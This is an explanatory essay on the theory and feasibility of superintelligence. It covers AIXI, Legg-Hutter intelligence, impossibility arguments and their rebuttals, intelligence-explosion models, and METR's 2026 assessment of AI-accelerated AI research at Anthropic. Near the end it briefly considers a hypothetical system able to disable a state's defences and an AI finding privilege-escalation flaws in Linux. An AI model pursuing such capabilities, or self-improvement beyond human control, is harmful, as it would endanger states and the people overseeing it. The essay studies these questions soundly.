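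Such a table is finite and therefore computable, but no program can produce the tables for larger and larger *k*, because that program would be computing AIXI. The tables also become too large to build. With ten possible signals from the environment at each step, a table for eighty steps would need about 10^80 entries, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe.

Computable agents lose AIXI's universality. AIXI relies on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that eventually learns to predict any computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows that no computable predictor can do this. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by repeatedly finding the bit it predicts next and writing down the opposite. This sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

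Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n* or more. Powerful general predictors are therefore complicated, even with unlimited time and data. Above some level of complexity, such predictors exist but nobody can prove that any particular one works. Legg puts that level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of the formal system and reference machine. The results extend to agents that act, since they have to predict their rewards. They count against deriving a superintelligence from a short equation, but they do not rule out finding a very good predictor by experiment.

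Approximations also lose the guarantee of eventual agreement. Two versions of Solomonoff induction with different reference machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. But Neth points out that every computable approximation must give zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, so they could disagree forever.

People have still built working approximations. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, presented the first that a computer could feasibly run. It samples possible futures instead of examining them all, and it replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, known as context trees. It gave encouraging results on various test problems. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), on the same approach, says that AIXI's generality "can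 be largely preserved". That seems generous, since Legg lists context-tree prediction among the methods that can learn some complex sequences but not others. The working agent keeps AIXI's method of predicting and then searching for the best action, but the proofs that made AIXI interesting don't carry over to it.

The theory also has a looser connection with current AI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as approximating Solomonoff induction with limited resources. They offer this as a reason to think current methods might achieve a lot, but say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

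### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine can change which agent ranks as more intelligent. For any two machines, the values of K differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. Legg and Hutter regard this limit as some protection, though they concede that the ranking can still change. A ten-bit difference multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

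Suppose that on another machine the first environment in the toy case has a complexity of 4 and the second a complexity of 2. X now scores 0.9/16 + 0.5/4, or about 0.181, and Y scores 0.6/16 + 0.9/4 + 1/1024, or about 0.263. Y now counts as more intelligent, although neither agent's behavior has changed. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the machine can be chosen so that any single environment determines almost the whole score.

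In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI act badly indefinitely. The damage to pure prediction is limited because new data keep correcting the predictor's mistakes, but an agent that chooses its own actions can keep missing the evidence it needs. They construct a reference machine that makes AIXI treat it as very likely that any departure from some routine leads to "hell", meaning zero reward for ever. AIXI therefore follows the routine and never discovers that departing from it is safe, unless the future reward it expects from the routine falls close to zero. For example, AIXI can stick to a routine of predicting only one bit in three correctly, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

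An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with another. There is also a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter also prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that acts at random, so Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not show that it is better than other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every agent meets this condition because, for any rival, there is an environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival.

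One could object that these reference machines are contrived, and that a sensible one would give sensible scores. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives this some support. It turned the measure into a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple machine, and minor modifications to that machine left the results much the same. But it tried only one basic machine design, and the paper treats the result as a single data point.

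The reply also depends on saying what makes a machine sensible. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) called this the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but the stable ranking it required does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from one that we already trust. We would still have to decide which machine to trust, and the test may not exclude the machines that cause problems. For example, a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so can run programs written for the ordinary machine with only about ten extra bits.

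Others have tried to repair the agent by making it explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible from its current position, for any choice of reference machine. To do this, it must try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap where its actions no longer matter, since its performance would then be the best possible from there. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad choice can permanently prevent AIXI from acting well and recommends exploration to ease the problem.

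*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) extends the objection to software in general. How well a program performs depends on the machine that interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. This seems right, but it weakens definitions that compare machines with people less, because we can still test a complete system, hardware included, on tasks that people also do.

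Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training a system on it. Someone must then decide which sources are of interest, and that is much the same as deciding how to count tasks under "virtually all tasks". The Legg-Hutter formula makes that decision precise by building it into the reference machine, but provides no method for making the decision.

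### Limits on any intelligent system

AIXI would need unlimited computing power, which no real machine will have. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list six kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | What no machine can do |
|---|---|
| Physics | Send information faster than light, erase information without using energy, or store unlimited information in a finite space |
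| Real time | Learn the result of an experiment before it has run, unless it can simulate the experiment accurately |
| Handling matter | Make every arrangement of matter that logic allows, or build things instantly |
| Observation | Measure the world with perfect precision, and so predict or control it completely |
| Computational complexity | Solve problems with less computation than they require |
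| Logic | Tell for every program whether it will stop, or settle every mathematical question by proof |

AIXI theory also implies that no learner can make fewer prediction errors than Solomonoff induction, when errors are averaged over all computable environments using the theory's weights. Even Solomonoff induction makes some errors, so a perfect reasoner would still need data. If a drug's effects take five years to appear and nobody can simulate them, a superintelligence would have to wait five years to observe them.

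These limits do not show that machines will stop near the human level, because human organisations face all of them too. Limits on computation usually describe the hardest cases, and approximate answers are often good enough. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

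If a computer could in principle simulate a person, the theory implies that, for any person, some computable agent would score higher. No computable agent reaches the top score, so no person does either, but computable agents can come arbitrarily close to it. The proof gives no method for finding a higher-scoring agent, and its only example may be a table too large to fit in the universe. It also doesn't show how much higher than a human an agent can score. Nobody knows what a human would score, and on some reference machines even an agent that does nothing scores almost perfectly.

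Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not a guide to building a modern engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency. For steam at 150°C and cooling water at 25°C, the limit is about 30%, and the best steam engines of the day managed around 5%. Physics therefore allowed much better engines, but how much better they would get, and how soon, depended on metals, money and decades of trial and error. AI researchers are in a weaker position than Carnot's readers, because they have no figure for how close today's systems come to the theoretical limit.

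## Whether the thing defined can be built

Human brains are physical objects, so the laws of nature permit intelligence at the human level. Most arguments that people could build a superintelligence start from this fact. They need further premises to show that machines could be as intelligent as humans, and others to show that machines could be far more intelligent. A premise that helps show that superintelligence can be built under one definition may not help under another.

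### The argument from brains

Chalmers set out this argument in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. In simplified form:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. An emulated brain would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level.
4. So, unless something gets in the way, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level before long.

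Emulating a brain means reproducing its workings in software closely enough that the software behaves much as the brain does. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries.

Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but thinks it does something that no computer can. If he is right, software cannot emulate a brain, though people might still build another device that uses the same physics. Most scientists don't share this view and see the difficulty as practical, because someone has to record the structure of about 86 billion neurons and know which details matter. The brain's existence shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but not that copying it is technically feasible, and Chalmers allows a lot of time for people to do so.

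Even if the emulation argument works, it shows only that AGI can be built. An emulation of an ordinary person would be about as clever as that person, so it would not meet any capability definition of superintelligence.

To go further, one has to argue that brains are well below the physical limit. Bostrom points out in his 2014 book that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while electronic and optical signals can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. These facts mainly support the speed form of superintelligence.

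They bear less on the quality form, in which a machine has thoughts that people could not reach however long they took. The best evidence that such a machine could be built is probably the difference between humans and chimpanzees. A human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic parts, yet only humans do algebra. This suggests that fairly modest changes to a brain can produce new kinds of ability. But it is only one comparison, and it doesn't show that another threefold increase would have a similar effect.

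### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues that if evolution produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan ahead and copy a useful feature from one design into another.

One problem with simulating evolution is the amount of computation it would take. Evolution produced intelligence over hundreds of millions of years, across a planet full of animals. In the 2014 book, Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2013 managed about 3 × 10^16, so even the low estimate was about 300 trillion times what it could do. Engineers would need shortcuts, and they have some, since they can select directly for intelligence and don't have to evolve an immune system.

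Another problem is that we could only have observed a success. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about the odds must live on a planet where it did. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses and crows provide a little more evidence, because they evolved clever behaviour separately from our ancestors, so some of the steps can't have been flukes. But they don't show that the last steps, to human intelligence, were easy.

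This argument matters less now than it did in 2010. AI companies train their models by an automatic search that adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. Without rerunning evolution, that search has produced systems that beat experts in many fields. We can now judge whether engineers can get near the human level by looking at the systems they have built.

To argue that machines can surpass human intelligence, Chalmers relies on an "extendible method", one that people can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get children ten times as clever. Brain emulation may have the same drawback, except that an emulation could be run faster. Machine learning seems extendible, because models have kept getting better with more data, more computing power and larger size. If engineers reach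 human level with an extendible method, improving it should give them a machine somewhat more intelligent than any person. To argue for a far more intelligent machine, Chalmers adds the premise that such machines will design better ones.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

A third argument is based on what the owners of a human-level AI could do with it just because it is software. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column of the table matches each advantage with the form of superintelligence it supports most directly.

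| Advantage | What it allows | Form it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or along many lines at once | Speed |
| Working memory | Keeping far more material in use at once than a person can | Speed, and perhaps quality |
| Independence from hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while running | Speed |
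| Exact copying | Starting, stopping and restoring copies that keep everything the original had learned | Collective |
| Sharing experience | Passing on what one copy learns to all the others | Collective |

Once a software expert exists, it can be copied thousands of times, whereas a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait for someone to finish many years of training. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle be more efficient than digital, so brains may keep an advantage in energy use. The energy each copy uses affects how many anyone can afford to run.

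The argument from these advantages to superintelligence is short:

1. People can build a human-level AI that runs on digital computers.
2. They can then run very many copies of it, each much faster than a person.
3. Enough fast copies working together would outperform any large group of human experts at virtually all tasks.
4. So people can build a superintelligence in Genewein and colleagues' sense.

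The premise that copies would outperform experts is the doubtful one. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to superintelligence. But by "human-level" they mean as capable as the median person, and it isn't obvious that a million people of average ability would discover general relativity, even with a century to think. The premise is much more plausible if the system being copied already matches experts in every field. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between AGI and superintelligence.

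Copies can also share weaknesses. Suppose one copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If five copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is right only 90% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five independent copies is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Human organisations avoid some shared errors by employing people who think differently. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether a group of near-identical AI models can gain in the same way.

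The digital advantages are good evidence that the speed and collective forms can be built, provided that someone first builds a human-level system. They give only weak support to the quality form, because running a mind faster or in more copies does not by itself give it new kinds of thought. A definition that accepts any route to better results, as Genewein and colleagues' does, requires only that the speed or collective form can be built.

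### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Some critics think engineers won't reach even the human level. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that building a system with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution *D*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, such that

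Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set that people might display in situation *s*. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the program's chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above chance. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If ten of a thousand possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1%. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough.

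Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors, Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists. The method needs only a small chance of finding it. They still conclude, in their "Ingenia Theorem", that no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

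The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given pairs (x, y), where x is a string of *n* bits and y is a single bit, and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for a huge class of other problems, including many that people have tried for decades to solve quickly.

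Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the puzzle's pairs as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new pairs. If any program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if none did, almost certainly no perfect program exists. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, so if the puzzle has no fast solution, no fast learning method exists.

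Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI produced in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. They argue that systems that appear human-like are "decoys" and that better tests will expose them.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points to a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof *D* can be any distribution that a program can sample from quickly, so the puzzle's pairs need not have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on those pairs and so not solve the puzzle. The theorem rules out only a fast method that learns every such distribution. Like Legg's proof that no computable predictor learns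 every computable sequence, it leaves open how well a method can do on the data we care about.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also make things people have already done impossible. The steps of the proof stay the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The steps would even stay the same for the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

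Real human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. A learning method that starts with a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to look for certain kinds of structure, can succeed where a blind search would fail. Children seem to do this when they learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with a human brain, which already contains much of the solution. That is fair, but it concedes that the right starting point makes the problem manageable, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find one.

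A person with pen and paper can carry out almost any procedure, but this probably doesn't repair the proof by making human behaviour almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy doubts that people do carry out arbitrary procedures, and learning is easier if the data include the written working. If the data leave it out, some of the behaviour may well be unlearnable, but failing to learn it need not make a machine less intelligent than we are. For example, people can't predict a message that someone has encrypted with a secret random key either.

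Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem doesn't prove AGI impossible. It doesn't show that AGI is possible, as Guerzhoy makes clear. Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

Even a repaired theorem would have limited bearing on superintelligence, because it would concern how closely a machine resembles people, whereas under a capability definition the machine has to get better results than they do. A chess program that plays moves no human would consider imitates grandmasters badly but still beats every one of them. The two standards overlap, though, because predicting what other people will do is one of the things people are good at. A machine that was very bad at it would fall short on some of the "virtually all tasks" in the definition, especially in jobs such as teaching and negotiating.

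### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith give a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. To build a machine with the same capacity, engineers would need a mathematical model of such a system that is accurate enough to run on a computer. Landgrebe and Smith hold that no such model is possible, and they conclude that the machine can't be built.

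Simple systems, such as the planets, follow a few fixed laws, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. In a complex system, by contrast, the parts change, and so do the ways they affect one another. Tiny differences can grow into large ones, and the same event can have different effects in different contexts. Past behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to future behaviour, which is a problem for any method that learns from data. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to conversation, where the right thing to say depends on who is speaking, what they want and what has already happened between them. They conclude that machines will not master human language.

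Building an intelligent machine doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular brain will do next month, which surely nobody will manage. The engineers who built AlphaGo had no model of the brain of Lee Sedol, the Go champion it beat in 2016. Even an emulated brain whose thoughts diverged from the original's after a few seconds would still count as a human-level intelligence if it remained just as clever.

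Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a trained neural network is also a mathematical model, and will break down when a conversation goes beyond what its training data cover. This can be tested. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and with GPT-4.5. When the model had instructions to adopt a persona, they picked it as the human 73% of the time. This makes it difficult to believe that conversation as such is beyond machines, although five-minute conversations don't show that the model could keep up a friendship for ten years.

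The unpredictability of complex systems is a good argument that no machine could foresee wars or steer an economy exactly. It is a much weaker argument against a superintelligence defined by comparison with people, because human experts can't do those things either.

### Borrowed concepts

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of Genewein and colleagues' report, raises a more specific doubt about the quality form. He suggests that AI may face an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from human writing, in which people have already turned the world into concepts such as force and cause. On this hypothesis, computation alone can recombine those concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones.

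Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. They may be right, but nobody can run the experiment at full scale because far too little text survives from that period. It also isn't obvious how well a human would do. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, and they had telescopes and laboratories.

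If the barrier exists, it might keep each AI system near the human level. Collective superintelligence might still be possible, because many fast copies using concepts humans already have could outwork any human organisation. AI systems might get past the barrier by forming concepts from raw observations and testing them by experiment, but progress would then depend on how fast experiments can be run.

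Some of AI's mathematical successes fit Lerchner's picture. According to The Decoder, the mathematician Thomas Bloom wrote that two major problems AI solved in 2026 turned out to be much easier than expected and needed "no big new theories". He expected AI to solve more such problems but thought they were probably a small proportion of those still open. AI has since settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so the proportion may be larger than he thought. Only a close study of the proofs would show how many contain a new concept rather than a very long and skilful use of old ones.

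### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Arguments from computational hardness depend on beliefs about which problems are hard, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used of those beliefs, about a logic problem called 3-SAT, turned out to be false. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that mention up to three variables each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes up to 2^n attempts. The best methods known until October took about 1.307^n steps, which is far fewer but still exponential. A hundred variables would take about 400 billion steps, and each further hundred multiplies that number by 400 billion.

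The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this kind of growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it about 25 years ago, and hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

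An OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October with a subexponential-time algorithm, meaning that for any *c*, however small, the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn). The algorithm also counts the solutions, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The proof checker Lean confirmed the result the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, but it still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic announced a refutation by one of its models on the same day as OpenAI.

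A subexponential algorithm can still be too slow to use. A hypothetical algorithm with a running time of 2^(n/log₂ n), which is subexponential, would take more than 10^30 steps for a thousand variables. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 50,000 years to finish. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP, in an interview published by The Standard, that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, agreed that the result is theoretical but thought much more efficient computing might be possible in many settings.

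The refutation removes the support for arguments that superintelligence is out of reach because it would have to solve a planning problem that takes exponential time if the hypothesis is true. The planning problem may still be hard, but showing that now requires a different argument.

The Ingenia Theorem is unaffected, because it relies on a different assumption. NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. (Since Dr. Ingenia's method may use randomness, the theorem strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption.) The new algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so it does not settle whether P equals NP. If P did equal NP, finding a short, efficient program that fits a set of examples would take only polynomial time, and the theorem's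 conclusion would fail.

The refutation does weaken what van Rooij and colleagues infer from their theorem, which is that learning human behaviour in situations of realistic complexity would take astronomical resources. NP-hardness alone never implied this. It means that the resources needed eventually outgrow every fixed power of *n*, but it doesn't determine how quickly, or at what size the problem becomes unmanageable. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the usual reason for expecting exponential growth. Without it, there is less reason to infer astronomical requirements from the lack of a polynomial bound.

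Hardness results also describe the worst cases. Guerzhoy gives the example of a logic problem in which each condition mentions only two variables. Computers solve this problem quickly, although it is a special case of a general problem that is NP-hard. To show that hardness rules out superintelligence, one would have to show that the tasks people care about are among the hard cases and that humans can do them anyway.

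### From hard tasks to virtually all tasks

The refutation is also evidence about feasibility because a machine found it. A single success is enough to refute a claim that a task is out of reach, so anyone who claimed in 2025 that no machine could overturn a central belief of theoretical computer science would have been wrong.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is another success of this kind. It shows that in three dimensions a solution can develop a singularity, a point where it stops being smooth, in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September and announced the proof a week later. About 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost of millions of dollars. This effort illustrates the digital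 advantages, since no university could assemble 10,000 mathematicians for a week at a few days' notice.

But a list of successes isn't enough to support a claim about "virtually all tasks", which also covers the tasks not on the list. There are two reasons to be cautious about generalizing from the successes. AI companies attack many open problems at once and report only the ones they solve, as Bloom observed, so outsiders don't know the failure rate. And mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program like Lean can check a finished proof automatically, which lets a system make a million bad attempts and keep the good one. No program can check whether a school has been well run, and it may take twenty years to find out. Genewein and colleagues list the lack of fast, reliable feedback on general abilities above the human level among the main obstacles to superintelligence.

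How strongly the evidence suggests that superintelligence can be built therefore depends on the definition. The 2025 prohibition campaign's press release defines it as a machine that beats all humans at most cognitive tasks. That looks feasible, since today's systems already beat experts in many fields and nobody has found a barrier that would stop them short of "most". Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a machine to beat tens of thousands of experts, reliably, at virtually all tasks. None of the impossibility arguments rules that out, and the advantages of digital systems make it plausible, but no experiment has come close to testing it. The best models are still inconsistent on questions about coffee mugs, which shows that a brilliant system isn't necessarily a reliable one. The least certain possibility is a machine that is better than people in kind, and not just in speed and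 number.

Under a definition that includes safety, people would have to build the control as well as the intelligence, and none of these arguments shows that they can. Under a threat definition, general intelligence hardly matters. System D, which can disable a state's defences but could not plan a holiday, doesn't need to match a human brain or do virtually all tasks. The most relevant evidence for D is instead an AI system, mentioned by Genewein and colleagues, that found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more control of a machine than they should have, and the system also drafted repairs. Whether anyone could build D depends largely on how many such flaws military networks contain and how quickly the defenders fix them.

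## From buildable to likely

A famous argument that superintelligence is likely, once machines get good enough, comes from Good's 1965 paper. It starts from his definition:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

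Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once somebody had built the first ultraintelligent machine. He also thought it more probable than not that this machine would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast turned out to be wrong, and it was a separate claim that his definition did not support.

### From a better designer to a better design

The first step is true by definition, and few people would dispute the second. Together they show that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that it can improve on its own design. Thousands of people work on a leading AI model, and a machine could be a better engineer than each of them but worse than all of them together. Genewein and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by requiring the machine to beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts, but then only a much more capable machine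 could start the explosion.

Even a designer that beats a whole company may find little left to improve. An engineer better than James Watt could get more work out of a ton of coal, but only up to the limit that Carnot found. Being better at design doesn't determine how much better the next design is, how long it takes or what it costs.

Chalmers argues that if there is a machine more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, unless something prevents it. He calls this the "extension premise" and defends it with a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine could design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor would be about 117 times as intelligent as the original.

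Chalmers's evidence is that small differences between people seem to have large effects on what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing important. This is suggestive, but Turing built on other people's work, and one comparison between humans is weak evidence about whether the fortieth machine could improve on itself as much as the first did. Without an agreed unit, the meaning of "10% more intelligent" is also unclear.

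Suppose there were such a unit, and the first machine scored 100, the same as the best human. Its first redesign adds 10 points, and every later round adds *r* times as much as the round before. After *n* rounds the score is

100 + 10 · (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1).

| Rounds | Score if r = 1.5 | Score if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 115 |
| 5 | 232 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 119.98 |
| 20 | 66,585 | Just under 120 |

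In both columns every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would. The scores grow without limit when *r* is 1.5 but stay below 120 when *r* is 0.5.

Progress that levels off can still reach a high limit. With *r* at 0.9 the limit is 200, and at 0.99 it is 1,100. Even 120 might meet Morris and colleagues' definition, which requires no minimum margin over the best human, though it hardly counts as "far surpassing" anyone.

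The length of each round also matters. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take 1,023 years, so even the runaway case would look like stagnation to anyone living through it. If each round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If *r* is also 1 or more, the score would grow without limit by a fixed date. This is the mathematical "singularity" that gives the idea its popular name. Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite natural systems something usually slows such growth long before that date, producing an S-shaped curve.

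### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that growth will slow too soon for such an explosion. He also argues that a claim this strong needs strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to doubt it.

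One objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research probably gets harder too, but reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply. A company could run 18 times as many within hours by taking computers from other work. If available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many after about 15 months.

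The history of chips strengthens the reply. While the number of researchers rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If those researchers had been programs running on the chips, their numbers could have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work. But chip-making also needs factories and experiments, which extra thinking doesn't provide.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to AI development. Suppose a company spends half the time it takes to develop a new model on thinking and coding, and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, development takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 0.54, of the original time, so the company is about 1.85 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the company would only be twice as fast, unless better thinking also reduced the number of experiments it needed.

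Thorstad adds that chips and energy run into physical limits, and that enormous increases in computing power have produced much smaller improvements in performance. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains. This is a good reason not to equate a thousand times the computing power with a thousand times the intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale for chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as much. Steady growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. Scores on the Legg-Hutter scale could not keep growing exponentially, because the scale stops at 1.

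Thorstad's objections make unlimited acceleration look doubtful. They are weaker against superintelligence under the capability definitions, because none of those definitions requires an intelligence explosion. A machine could still surpass any group of human experts before growth slowed for all the reasons he gives.

### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Until recently this debate had almost no data. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, they saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing power, and held about 15 interviews.

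The main measure, an index that combines a model's scores on many tests, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

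METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Infobae adds that the estimate may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

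Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Not all the redactions made the company look better. METR said that Anthropic's own public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

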